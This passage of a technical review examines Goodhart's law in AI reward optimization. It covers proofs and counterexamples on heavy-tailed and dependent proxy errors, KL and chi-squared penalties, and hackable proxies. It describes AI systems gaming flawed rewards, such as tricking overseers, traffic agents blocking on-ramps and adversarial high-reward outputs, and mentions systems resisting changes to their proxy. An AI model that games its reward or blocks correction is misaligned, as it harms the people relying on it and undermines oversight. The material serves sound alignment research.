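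Thomas expected similar results to hold even if the independence assumption were relaxed substantially, and said it would be interesting if they didn't. In 2024 a co-author was less hopeful in the comments on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, conceding that the conditioning result requires independence. The co-author called the assumption "pretty unrealistic" and said there was no obvious way to weaken it. Nobody in either discussion named a real system in which anyone had checked that independence holds.

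### Is the error a real quantity?

Another critic disliked writing U as V + X because it suggests that the proxy is true utility plus noise everywhere. A badly misspecified proxy might instead have nothing to do with true utility outside the situations it was trained on. Subtracting any function V from any other function U gives something that looks like an error term, but it depends on V because V was used to compute it. Thomas had already granted that it might be more natural to start with U and V and treat X as an artificial construction.

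Suppose that U and V are unrelated. Then the covariance of X with V is minus the variance of V, so X and V are far from independent and Theorem 5 doesn't apply. But selecting on U has no effect on V, which stays at the baseline at every threshold. Under Theorem 5, V also ends at the baseline, but only after a temporary improvement. The critic's case is therefore a reason to doubt the model, but not to be more optimistic.

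The co-author replied that X has a natural meaning in two situations. The proxy may reward something that isn't part of true utility, such as tricking an overseer, or it may omit a part of true utility, perhaps one that never came up in training. Both fit the equation U = V + X, but omitting something generally makes the error X depend on true utility V. If V = A + B and the proxy measures only A, the error is −B. If A and B are independent and have equal variance, the correlation between error and true utility is −0.71.

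That correlation is harmless on its own, because selecting for A doesn't change B, so expected V still rises by one point for every point of U. Selecting for A becomes a problem if getting more of A means getting less of B, and whether that happens doesn't depend on how heavy the tails are.

Elsewhere the co-author compared the error X to the residuals that statisticians study, on the grounds that U is an estimator's best estimate of V. This comparison supports assuming that the error is uncorrelated with U rather than with V. If U is the average of V given everything the estimator knows, then outcomes with a score of u have an average V of exactly u. Outcomes selected for scoring above any threshold therefore have an average V equal to their average score. The theorems with independent errors are about a cruder proxy, which uses a noisy measurement as its estimate without correcting for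 the noise.

A reward model that was perfectly calibrated in this sense would solve the problem. But people can only check calibration where they have data. A model that is well calibrated on ordinary outputs may be badly wrong about unusual ones, so the argument again depends on what happens in unfamiliar situations.

### Is training like conditioning?

Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters in small steps that improve its score. Thomas says this process has too many biases of its own to list. A commenter asked why, in that case, anyone should need a special reason to expect training to differ from conditioning.

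The reply was that gradient descent has biases, but when the only training signal is V + X, people would have to engineer those biases to favour V over X. It also cited experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao et al., 2022), in which optimization and overoptimization occurred at the same relative rate in reinforcement learning as in conditioning. The reply's null hypothesis was therefore that training does about as well as conditioning.

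Calling a claim the null hypothesis assigns the burden of proof but isn't evidence for the claim. The experiments are evidence, but they don't make reinforcement learning and best-of-N selection interchangeable. Thomas cites the same work for the finding that, at a given level of optimization, reinforcement learning moves much further from the base policy in KL divergence. And although we can't tell from the sum U which part of it is error, V and X may come from different features of an output, which training may pick up at different rates. Training also can't directly reinforce a trick that has never appeared in the model's outputs.

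Training can also do worse than conditioning. In one commenter's example, a million ordinary sentences have rewards spread evenly between 0 and 100, and one adversarial sentence has a reward of 100,000. Conditioning on a reward above 99 leaves about 10,000 ordinary sentences and the adversarial one, so the chance of picking the adversarial sentence is about 1 in 10,000.

Suppose the base policy picks all of these sentences equally often, and a developer trains it with a KL penalty of strength β. The optimal policy weights each sentence by exp(U/β). It produces the adversarial sentence about 2% of the time when β is 10,000 and 99.8% of the time when β is 5,000. Even at 5,000, the average reward of the ordinary sentences rises only from 50 to about 50.2. Any penalty weak enough to raise that average noticeably makes the optimal policy produce the adversarial sentence almost every time.

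A real training run might not reach the optimal policy. A run that sampled 100,000 sentences from the base policy would have about a 10% chance of encountering the adversarial one. If it never did, the trained policy could easily be safer than the optimal policy, and perhaps safer than conditioning too.

Another complication is that correlation isn't causation. Suppose people rate research partly by who produced it, which an AI system can't change. To get the same rating as a respected researcher, the system has to make up the difference another way. Its highly rated papers will then be unlike the highly rated papers people have seen before, and the old relationship between rating and quality may not hold for them. Another commenter thought this was closer to what Manheim and Garrabrant call extremal failure, but the first commenter replied that it doesn't require an especially high score.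 If that is right, conditioning on a pool of past papers could miss a failure that appears under modest optimization.

### What is left without independence?

A reader of *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* asked what happens to V if both V and X are heavy-tailed. A co-author answered that anything could happen, and that drawing any conclusion would require assuming a joint distribution for V and X and using a different model of selection. The reader concluded that without independence "we can predict effectively nothing", so people could justify almost any view of how Goodhart's law will turn out in real life.

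The objection is about right for conditioning with heavy-tailed errors, where moving the errors from ones to sixes was enough to change the final value of V from 1 to 6. But it doesn't apply to Corollary 1, on KL-penalized training with a heavy-tailed proxy, because that result doesn't assume independence. Corollary 1 is still only an existence result, though.

The co-author also said that when errors are dependent, people would need to know how good the outcomes with extremely large errors are. The co-author thought an arbitrary outcome that people had overrated by 10 trillion points probably wouldn't be especially good. That is a sensible guess about the outcomes, but it doesn't follow from any theorem.

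The co-author expected errors to have heavier tails than true utility and, when the reader asked, gave some reasons. One was that Goodhart's law is common in the real world, where most measures work only because people notice and fix them when they stop tracking the goal. Another was that systems that exploit flawed rewards often reach very high scores. The first reason is weak evidence about tails, because dependent errors with light tails could produce the same failures. The co-author allowed that things might be different if the reward model were as smart as the policy and developers kept updating it.

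Rejecting independence also weakens the case for optimism, because the theorems in which V grows without limit, Theorems 4 and 6, both rely on it. This is easy to miss. Kwa and colleagues write in their abstract that optimal policies achieve arbitrarily high utility under weaker KL penalties when the error is light-tailed, but they don't mention independence in that sentence. A developer who missed it might measure a reward model's errors, find no extreme ones and conclude that it is safe to optimize hard.

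The earlier example with the hack shows why that would be a mistake. Its errors never exceed 0.28, and bounded errors have the lightest possible tails, but optimizing hard still takes true utility well below the baseline.

A comment on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* makes a related point about Theorem 6, in which expected V grows without limit when errors are independent and normal. If the errors disappear for outcomes with very high or very low V, and stay normal with a mean of zero for the rest, expected V stops growing. Making raters more accurate about the best outcomes therefore removes the good result. The comment calls such successes fragile and says they happen for the wrong reason, because they require raters to overestimate excellent outcomes as much as mediocre ones.

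A critic who dismisses Theorem 5 because real errors aren't independent can't take reassurance from Theorems 4 and 6, which also assume independence. Anyone who accepts independence in order to use Theorem 5 also has to accept that light-tailed errors would often be harmless.

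## Which conclusions survive when error depends on true utility?

When people keep only the outcomes with a proxy score of at least t, an outcome with true utility v has this chance of being kept:

Pr(X ≥ t − v | V = v).

If error is independent of true utility V, a better outcome is always at least as likely as a worse one to pass the selection threshold, because it needs less error. But when error depends on V, a worse outcome can be more likely to pass because its errors tend to be larger. Selection then raises or lowers V depending on which effect is stronger at high thresholds.

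### Normal errors that correlate with true utility

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart’s law*, drop the independence assumption in two cases. In one of them, V and X are jointly normal with means of zero, variances a and b, and covariance c. As the threshold t rises,

E[V | U > t] ≈ t · (a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

The numerator is the covariance of U with V and the denominator is the variance of U, so the slope has the same sign as the correlation between proxy and true utility before selection. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = 0, the slope is 1/5, as in the earlier example. With c = −1.5, the initial correlation is −0.35 and the slope is −1/4, so a threshold of 100 gives an expected V of about −25. Majka and El-Mhamdi exclude such cases by assuming that V has a larger variance than X, which makes a + c positive.

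Under this kind of dependence, a positive correlation among ordinary outcomes is enough to conclude that V will keep growing however strong the selection becomes. The correlation among the selected outcomes still falls to zero for every value of c, which Majka and El-Mhamdi call the benign version of Goodhart's law.

They also conclude that a negative covariance between error and true utility helps V and that a positive one hurts it. With a = 4 and b = 1, the slope is 1 for c = −1, 0.8 for c = 0 and 0.71 for c = 1. But the covariance also changes how spread out the scores are, so the same threshold is stricter in some cases than in others. When selection raises U by one standard deviation, V rises by 1.73, 1.79 and 1.89 respectively, so by this measure V gains most when the covariance is positive.

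The joint normal distribution is a special case because expected V is the same linear function of U at every score. It can't represent the proxies that critics of the theorems worry about, which behave differently in unfamiliar situations.

### Heavy-tailed errors on bad outcomes

In Majka and El-Mhamdi's other case, V has an exponential distribution with mean 1, so the baseline is 1 and the minimum is 0. The error's distribution depends on V. With its scale set to 1, for x above 1,

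Pr(X > x | V = v) = exp(−v · (xᵏ − 1)).

Outcomes with V near zero have by far the largest errors. Averaged over all outcomes, X follows a power law, exceeding x with probability x⁻ᵏ. As the threshold t rises, the expected V of the selected outcomes shrinks like t⁻ᵏ, towards its minimum. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the strong Goodhart's law. El-Mhamdi's earlier paper with Hoang used the term less strictly, requiring only that further optimization make things worse.

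Surprisingly, expected V falls faster as the threshold rises when the error's tail is lighter. At a threshold of 100, expected V is about 0.0001 for k = 2 and 0.000001 for the lighter tail with k = 3. This difference depends on comparing equal thresholds. Expected V and the fraction of outcomes that clear a threshold t are both about t⁻ᵏ, so among the top 1 in 10,000 outcomes, expected V is about 0.0001 for every k. A lighter tail makes a score of 100 rarer without making equally strict selection more harmful.

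What does the damage is the pairing of large errors with low V. Take k = 2, keep the distributions of V and X exactly as they are, and change only which errors go with which outcomes:

| Pairing | Average V of the top 1 in 10,000 | Limit under ever stricter selection |
|---|---|---|
| Majka and El-Mhamdi's, with large errors on bad outcomes | 0.0001 | 0, the minimum |
| Independent | About 1 | 1, the baseline |
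| Largest errors on the best outcomes | 10.2 | No limit |

So even knowing the distributions of V and X perfectly isn't enough to tell whether selection would ruin V or raise it indefinitely.

Measuring the errors separately at each value of V wouldn't help, because when k is at least 1, the error is light-tailed at every positive value of V. It is heavy-tailed overall only because the tail keeps getting longer as V approaches zero.

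### Errors that are right on average

The proxy in that example overrates bad outcomes on average, but El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which unbiased errors are also harmful. V is never positive, and −V has an exponential distribution with mean 1, so the baseline is −1. At every value of V, the error has a mean of zero and the same variance. But its tail is heavier for worse outcomes, with a density that falls off as x⁻⁵ when V is 0 and ever closer to x⁻⁴ as V becomes more negative. They prove that the expected V of the selected outcomes goes to minus infinity.

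Of any two values of V, the worse has the heavier tail and eventually wins. But very bad outcomes are also rare to begin with, which makes the descent extremely slow. Ignoring constants, the share of selected outcomes with V = −v is proportional to

exp(−v − ln t/(1 + v)),

which is largest at v = √(ln t) − 1. The most common V among the selected is about −2.7 at a threshold of one million and −4.3 at a threshold of one trillion. If the errors have a standard deviation of about 1, far fewer than one outcome in a trillion scores a million or more. The theorem is a good reason not to rely on the mean and variance of the errors, and a poor guide to how much harm any feasible amount of selection would do.

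### Light-tailed errors lose their guarantee

Kwa and colleagues say that their optimistic results are false under the obvious ways of weakening independence. Their footnoted example has errors that are unbiased and light-tailed at every value of V. V is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. They state that the expected V of the selected outcomes approaches 0, the baseline.

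The limit appears to be 1 instead. An outcome outside the noisy range clears the threshold only if V itself is at least t, which has a probability of roughly exp(−t²/2). An outcome inside the range needs an error of at least t − v, which has a probability of roughly

exp(−(t − v)²/8) = exp(−t²/8) · exp(tv/4) · exp(−v²/8).

For large t this is far more likely, so almost all the selected outcomes come from inside the range. Among those, exp(−t²/8) is the same for every v, so it doesn't affect the distribution. The factor exp(tv/4) increases with v, and does so more steeply when t is larger. Multiplying by V's original density gives a distribution proportional to exp(tv/4 − 5v²/8) between −1 and 1 (leaving out a factor that hardly varies). Most of this distribution lies close to v = 1, at a typical distance of about 4/t. Expected V is 0.57 at a threshold of 10 and 0.96 at a threshold of 100.

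A limit of 0 would be correct if the errors inside the range were heavy-tailed, for the same reason as in Theorem 5.

The footnote's main point still holds after the correction. Expected V would grow without limit if every outcome had the same normal error. Removing the error from the best and worst outcomes caps the gain at 1, but V still ends above the baseline, so this isn't catastrophic Goodhart.

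The example is much stronger if we move the noisy range. Suppose the error has variance 4 only when V is between −3 and −2. By the same argument, V now approaches −2, the upper end of the range. The table gives the average V of the selected outcomes.

| Keep outcomes with U of at least | Error on every outcome | Error only for V between −1 and 1 | Error only for V between −3 and −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
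| (no selection) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.4 | −1.6 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 0.6 | −2.2 |
| 100 | 20.0 | 1.0 | −2.0 |

The proxy in the last column has a correlation of 0.96 with true utility because only about 2% of outcomes have any error. Its errors are unbiased and light-tailed. About 1 outcome in 700 scores 3 or more on the proxy, and selecting those works very well. But about 1 in 300,000 scores 5 or more, and nearly all of those are bad outcomes with large positive errors.

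KL-penalized training ends in the same place. Without independence, the optimal policy's distribution of V is proportional to

f_V(v) · exp(v/β) · E[exp(X/β) | V = v],

where f_V is V's density under the base policy. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* derives an equivalent formula for a reward that mixes true quality with a spurious feature. Under independence the last factor is a constant, which is why the error dropped out in the derivation for Theorem 4. In the last column's example it equals exp(2/β²) inside the noisy range and 1 outside it. As β shrinks, the optimal policy moves almost all its probability into the range, and its average V approaches −2.

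That example meets every condition in the formal statement of Theorem 4, yet V doesn't go to infinity, so the theorem also needs independence. Kwa and colleagues found that the reward models they tested appeared light-tailed. They suspect that dependence also explains why experimenters have nonetheless seen true utility fall under optimization.

### Harm from bounded errors

In the examples so far, a large error still has to occur by chance. In the earlier hack example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, each output has a fixed score, so the errors don't depend on chance. They are −0.28 for the good answer, −0.12 for the mediocre one and 0.24 for the hack.

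Under the base policy, U and V have a covariance of 0.0097 and standard deviations of 0.070 and 0.156, so their correlation is 0.88. Full optimization still lowers true utility from 0.743 to 0.4.

The correlation is high because the hack makes up only 2% of outputs. If it made up 0.2%, with the other two answers equally likely, the correlation would be 0.99, but full optimization would still end at 0.4. A rarer hack makes the proxy look better and takes more optimization to reach, but it's just as bad once the policy gets there.

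Bounded errors give some protection. The errors span a range of 0.52, so the highest-scoring output is at most 0.52 worse than the best one. Since the best output is worth 0.9, the highest-scoring one is worth at least 0.38. But the best output is only 0.157 better than the baseline, so this kind of guarantee rules out harm only if the errors span 0.157 or less, regardless of how heavy their tails are.

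El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a more elaborate case, a recommendation algorithm whose suggestions gradually change what its user wants. The proxy underestimates how fast those wants change. Across randomly drawn settings of the algorithm, the proxy's correlation with the true goal is 0.8. Of 100,000 settings, the one with the highest proxy score has a true value of 986, while the best has a true value of about 56,500. The setting the proxy favors is therefore far worse than the best one, though not necessarily worse than an average one.

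### What a correlation can guarantee

A proxy's positive correlation with the true reward under the base policy is useful only if the trained policy stays close enough to the base policy. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) formalizes this. It defines a proxy as a reward that correlates positively with the true reward under the base policy, and reward hacking as optimization that produces a policy with lower true reward than the base policy.

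They measure distance by chi-squared divergence, which for single outputs is

χ²(P‖Q) = Σ P(x)²/Q(x) − 1,

where Q is the base policy and P the trained one. Let r be the correlation of U with V under the base policy, σ_U and σ_V their standard deviations, and ΔU and ΔV the changes in their averages from the base policy to the trained one. Then

ΔV/σ_V ≥ (1/r) · [ΔU/σ_U − √((1 − r²) · χ²)].

To prove the bound, we first rescale U and V to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy. Then U = rV + √(1 − r²) · W, where W also has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with V. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving to the trained policy can change the average of W by at most √χ². Any gain in the proxy beyond √(1 − r²) · √χ² must therefore come from V. The proof requires finite variances and a positive r, but not independence.

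Applied to the three-output example, the bound gives:

| Policy | χ² | Guaranteed V | Actual V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0 | 0.743 | 0.743 |
| Always the good answer | 1.04 | 0.829 | 0.900 |
| 95% good answer, 5% hack | 0.97 | 0.834 | 0.875 |
| Always the hack | 49 | 0.370 | 0.400 |

To the nearest percentage point, the third policy has the highest guarantee of any policy. A developer who maximized the bound instead of the proxy would choose it and raise V well above the baseline, even though the hack scores higher on the proxy. For the policy that always produces the hack, the bound correctly guarantees no improvement and is within 0.03 of the true value.

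KL divergence can't give a bound like this. The earlier power-law policy has a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats, but its chi-squared divergence is about 100 million, because chi-squared divergence grows with the ratio P(x)/Q(x) rather than its logarithm.

For systems that act over many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues compare how often two policies visit each state and take each action there, which they call the occupancy measure. Comparing only the action probabilities in each state can miss large differences. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step looked similar to the base policy but left patients' glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

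The experiments tested the idea in five simulated settings where the proxy correlated positively with the true reward under the base policy. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better.

| Setting | Base policy | Proxy without a penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
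| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato-watering robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Unpenalized optimization ended below the baseline every time. In the traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed, and the trained cars blocked the on-ramps so that traffic already on the highway could move freely. For the language model, the "true" reward came from a larger reward model rather than human judgement. The two kinds of penalty coincide in that case because each response counts as a single action.

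These results don't show how common such harm is, since several of the settings were already known examples of reward hacking. The results with a penalty are also better than a developer could usually expect in practice, because they use whichever penalty strength gave the highest true reward. Developers of real systems usually can't measure true reward well enough to choose the penalty this way.

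The bound has the same difficulty, because calculating r requires knowing V on a sample of the base policy's outputs. Chi-squared divergence is hard to measure too. Laidlaw and colleagues train a second neural network to estimate it, and that network has to estimate very large ratios for behaviour the base policy almost never produces. They also stress that the bound guarantees V has risen if the right-hand side is positive, but doesn't guarantee that an improvement is possible.

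More fundamentally, the guarantee disappears when a policy moves far from its starting point. Suppose r is 0.99, and a trained policy spends half its time on outputs that the base policy produces once in a million. Its chi-squared divergence is about 250,000, so the proxy would have to rise by about 70 standard deviations before the bound guaranteed any improvement. The bound can certify modest improvements on a base policy that is already good. But the argument for catastrophe is about systems that do things their base policies would almost never do, and the bound gives no useful guarantee for those.

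### Which results need independence?

Another result holds without independence. If a developer gradually weakens a very strong KL penalty, the optimal policy's average V initially changes at a rate of Cov(U, V) per unit of 1/β, provided an optimal policy exists. So if U and V are positively correlated, a little training raises average V, even in the example with the hack.

| Conclusion | If error may depend on true utility | Reason |
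|---|---|---|
| A small KL divergence doesn't limit a heavy-tailed proxy, and V needn't rise with it (Theorems 1 to 3, Corollary 1) | Holds | The proofs use the distributions of U and V separately |
| A little KL-penalized training raises V if U and V correlate positively | Holds | The initial rate is Cov(U, V) |
| Correlation and chi-squared divergence limit the loss of V | Holds | Cauchy–Schwarz inequality |
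| Heavy-tailed error returns V to the baseline (Theorem 5) | Needs independence | The same two distributions can also send V to its minimum or to infinity |
| Light-tailed error lets V grow without limit (Theorems 4 and 6) | Can reverse | V ends at −2 when only outcomes between −3 and −2 have errors |
| Conditioning never takes V below the baseline | Can reverse | The same example, and Majka and El-Mhamdi's heavy-tailed one |

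Each example assumes, without explaining why, that bad outcomes have the largest errors. Theorems about trade-offs over limited resources are attempts to explain why they would.

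## Do any Goodhart theorems derive harm below the baseline?

In the theorems behind *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, true utility V ends up at the level it would have had with no selection. One reader liked the math but objected to the word "catastrophic", because that level is "where we started from". Someone at an AI company might find this result encouraging, because it suggests that optimizing too hard does no harm.

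A co-author replied that they had meant to echo "catastrophic forgetting", the machine learning term for a network losing its ability at an old task when it is trained on a new one. Such a network isn't much worse than chance at the old task. Maier and colleagues use "catastrophic" more strictly, only for cases in which expected true utility goes to minus infinity, as it does in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's example with dependent errors.

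The co-author also argued that a random outcome can be a disaster. If an agent is too weak to do much damage, its random behaviour leaves people free to get on with their lives. But a superintelligent system behaving randomly might irreversibly put the world into a random state.

That may be right, but then the disaster comes from the pool of outcomes, not from the theorem. If the average thing a system could do is terrible, V would be terrible even without optimization. The argument also switches between two baselines. After optimization, V is no lower than the pool's average, but it may be catastrophically lower than in a world where nobody built the system. Step 3 of the argument for catastrophe depends on the second comparison.

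### Hackable proxies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when improving a proxy U could lower true utility V. They call U hackable if some policy has a higher average U but a lower average V than another policy. They prove that when every policy is available, including randomized ones, U is hackable unless it ranks all policies exactly as V does, or U or V is the same for every policy. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, but nothing about tails or independence.

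The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1, but the proxy leaves out the kitchen. If the robot has to clean the same rooms every day, the proxy is unhackable, because any improvement on it adds at least 1 and neglecting the kitchen loses at most 1. If the robot can randomize, the proxy becomes hackable. Cleaning the kitchen every day and the attic with 90% probability scores 0.9 on the proxy and is worth 1.9, on average. Switching to cleaning only the attic every day raises the proxy score to 1 but lowers the true value to 1.

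The general proof is easiest for policies that can flip a coin at the start and remember the result. If a proxy is unhackable and neither measure is constant, some policy is best on both measures and some policy is worst on both. A weighted coin flip between these two gives a mixed policy. Any other policy has the same average U as a mixture with some probability α of following the best policy, and the same average V as a mixture with some probability β. If α and β differed, a mixture with a probability halfway between them would score higher than that policy on one measure and lower on the other, so the proxy would be hackable. Therefore α = β for every policy, which means U and V rank all policies identically.

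The result still holds when we consider only policies whose proxy scores are within any fixed distance of the best score. It no longer holds when the system is restricted to a finite list of policies, because there is then always some unhackable proxy that isn't equivalent to true utility.

Almost every proxy is hackable, so we learn very little about how dangerous a proxy is from knowing that it is hackable. In the cleaning example, a robot that fully optimizes the proxy cleans the attic and the bedroom every day, which is worth at least 2. If it had started from the routine worth 1.9, full optimization would have improved on that routine, even though the robot could have passed through a worse policy on the way.

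Skalse and colleagues recognize that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They also note that the definition is symmetric, so it counts behaviour with a low proxy score and high true utility. Such behaviour is rarely a worry, because a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change by accident. They still conclude that learned rewards "cannot be safely optimized", which is a stronger claim than their theorem supports.

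Laidlaw and colleagues' definition avoids this problem because it counts only harm below the baseline. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes it as the less strict of the two definitions, in that it requires less of a proxy. But establishing when such harm happens still requires a theorem.

### Trade-offs over limited resources

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, derive harm from trade-offs. In their model, a state of the world consists of several features, and people always want more of each. A constraint limits which states are possible, and raising any feature uses up some of what the constraint allows. Each feature has a minimum value. The designer's proxy rises with some features and leaves out at least one. The system changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as it can get.

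If the system's optimization of the proxy converges, every feature the proxy omits ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted feature were still above that value, the system could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to increase a feature in the proxy, and score higher.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of an algorithm that recommends content. The designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. True utility V is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose it is the sum of those two, and no feature can go below zero. If revenue and engagement start at 2 each and diversity and well-being start at 6 each, V starts at 16. Optimizing the proxy raises revenue and engagement to about 7.1 each and lowers the other two to zero, so V falls to 14.1.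 But if revenue and engagement start at 1 each and the others at 5 each, V starts at 12 and the same optimization raises it to 14.1. So omitting features from the proxy isn't enough to establish harm below the baseline, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that driving them to their minimums "may not even be suboptimal".

Their main theorem gives an exact condition for unlimited harm. For every level v, the set of possible states with V of at least v must be compact, which here means closed and bounded. Roughly, any state far enough away, in any direction, is either impossible or bad. This condition holds if and only if, for every level v, every such proxy and every omitted feature, setting that feature's floor low enough makes optimization drive V to v or lower.

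A sufficient condition is that the more people have of a feature, the less they value an additional unit relative to the resources it uses. The formal version adds some technical requirements. Suppose there are two features, a and b, with a + b at most 2. The world starts at a = b = 1, and the proxy is a alone. The table compares two possible true utilities. V = (1 − e⁻ᵃ) + (1 − e⁻ᵇ) has diminishing returns, and V = a + b has constant returns.

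| Floor of the omitted feature b | Final a | Final V, diminishing returns | Final V, constant returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| (no optimization) | 1 | 1.26 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.86 | 2 |
| −3 | 5 | −18.1 | 2 |
| −10 | 12 | −22,024 | 2 |

With constant returns, a unit taken from b is worth as much in a, so nothing is lost. V falls below the baseline in every row with diminishing returns, but the fall is enormous only when the floor is low. The theorem therefore shows that some omitted feature will get extremely bad, given the assumption that it can.

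The model also explains why the worst outcomes should have the largest errors, which was only an assumption in the examples with dependent errors. In the last row, the proxy is 12 and V is −22,024, so the error is 22,036. Using up b gives this state both its high proxy score and its low V.

### Are the trade-offs real?

One critic objects that the paper chooses a setting in which Goodhart's law is certain to cause trouble, rather than first choosing a setting and then asking whether it does. The paper assumes that raising any feature always uses up resources, which guarantees trade-offs, and the critic thinks this assumption is false more often than not. Another critic complains that the model makes positive-sum changes impossible.

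That second complaint is overstated, because the world needn't start at the limit of what is possible, and until it gets there, every feature can increase together. The model does exclude cases where more of one valued feature makes more of another possible, such as a factory whose output depends on its workers' health. A system that maximizes that factory's output would look after the workers' health, even if health isn't in the proxy, up to the point where more health stops adding to output.

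A blogger who had heard Hadfield-Menell present the result developed this into a broader objection. Many of the things people value go together in the states of the world that are easy to reach. It's hard to raise one without raising another, and the more of them the proxy includes, the harder it is to raise those without raising the others. Part of the reason is that an agent chooses from a set of actions much smaller than the set of possible states of the world, and each action affects many features at once.

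The blogger also recognized the obvious reply that a more capable system can find ways to separate these features. A factory manager may be unable to raise output while neglecting the workers, but a system able to replace the workers with robots can. The correlation between output and the workers' health depended on what the manager was able to do.

The blogger therefore proposed thinking of the problem as a race between the proxy's error and the margin of error within which optimizing the proxy still approximately optimizes true utility. The margin shrinks as capability grows, but the error may shrink too if AI systems get better at learning what people want. Things go well if the error shrinks faster than the margin. Otherwise, the system ends up destroying much of what people value. Techniques that limit a system's side effects could widen the margin, while other safety problems could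 make even a perfect proxy unsafe. The blogger didn't claim to know whether the error would shrink fast enough.

A commenter replied that the two curves can go wrong in more ways than they can go right, so the burden of proof is on the optimists. But counting the possible curves doesn't show how probable each one is, and the same argument would make most engineering look hopeless. The race seems to describe the disagreement better than either side's starting position does, mainly because people could in principle measure both the proxy's error and the margin. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem covers only the case where the system is already capable enough to vary features freely and the proxy never improves.

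Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show two ways to avoid the loss. If the system must leave the omitted features unchanged, and the proxy values the remaining ones as people do, any gain in the proxy is a gain in true utility. If people can instead replace the proxy at regular intervals, they can repeatedly choose the features that currently matter most to them relative to the resources those features require, and true utility rises as long as those features matter strictly more than the rest. Combining the two methods leads to the best possible state.

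These results have demanding conditions. When the system sacrifices an omitted feature, it must get as much as possible in return. Otherwise it might destroy well-being for a negligible gain in revenue, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. It also must not change the world faster than people can react, or interfere with their attempts to change the proxy. Step 4 of the argument for catastrophe contradicts the last condition.

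### How much information does a safe proxy need?

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, whose energy-grid example appeared earlier, drop the assumption that the proxy omits a feature. Their theorem concerns how much information about true utility a proxy would need to be safe. The designer specifies a reward for each outcome, and the agent, which knows exactly how its actions affect the world, chooses the policy with the highest expected reward. Marklund and colleagues call such an objective consequentialist because it depends only on outcomes.

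They compare the result with two reference values, both of them averages of true utility V:

- The contemporary value, V₀, is what the best policy achieves if whoever chooses it knows nothing specific about either true utility or how actions lead to outcomes.
- The primordial value, V̄, is what the agent achieves if it knows the environment perfectly but maximizes a reward that the designer chose with no information about true utility.

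Marklund and colleagues are interested in worlds where V̄ is below V₀, so that simple or random behaviour is fairly safe and the expert pursuit of an arbitrary goal is not. A forum commenter offered a reason to expect this. A system that maximizes paperclips will probably lower the number of happy people, because the world is already set up to keep that number high. The system is as likely to raise as to lower a quantity that nobody tries to control.

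They then place a safety threshold V† between the two values and define a catastrophe as an expected V below V†. This is closer to the ordinary meaning than Kwa and colleagues' usage, because the outcome is worse than uninformed behaviour would have achieved. How bad it is depends on where V† is, and the definition doesn't include deaths or irreversibility, which a model of extinction would need.

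The theorem gives a minimum for the mutual information I(V; U), the number of bits of information about true utility that the proxy contains. Any message from which the designer could construct the proxy must be at least this long on average. If the agent's expected V is at least V†, then

I(V; U) ≥ (1/p) · KL(V† ‖ V̄ + σ/2).

Here σ is the standard deviation of V under the arbitrary reward, and KL(x ‖ y) is the KL divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities x and y. For each outcome, a fully informed agent that tried to bring it about would succeed with some probability, averaged over the environments it might be in. The quantity p is the largest of these probabilities.

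The result requires that:

- The true utilities of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution.
- True utility is independent of which outcomes the agent can bring about, and with what probabilities.
- Given true utility, the proxy contains no further information about the environment.
- The agent knows the environment and maximizes the expected proxy perfectly.

The proof also assumes that V is scaled so that V ≤ 1 and V̄ ≥ 0, and that V† ≥ V̄ + σ/2.

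The factor 1/p is there because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be attainable. If p is 1 in 1,000, even a perfect agent has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching any particular outcome, so its expected V is at most the average over the proxy's top 1,000 outcomes. (The proof first recalibrates the proxy, which can't lower the agent's expected V.) For those 1,000 to be much better than arbitrary outcomes, the proxy has to contain separate information about each one, because their utilities are independent.

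Marklund and colleagues consider a simple case where V is 1 for safe outcomes and 0 for the rest. This allows a slightly stronger bound, with V̄ in place of V̄ + σ/2. If one outcome in a million is safe, p is 1 in 1,000, and V† is 0.5, the divergence is about 9 bits. The proxy must then contain at least 9,000 bits about true utility, roughly the amount in 200 words of plain text. If p were one in a trillion, the minimum would be about a terabyte.

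So the theorem alone doesn't establish that a safe proxy is infeasible. To argue that, Marklund and colleagues rely on estimates of the quantities in the theorem. In their example of a coding agent, an outcome is a record of everything the agent will observe, including prompts, data and logs. They suggest that specifying one such record might take terabytes, and that the designer might need to specify millions or billions of them in case most turn out to be unattainable.

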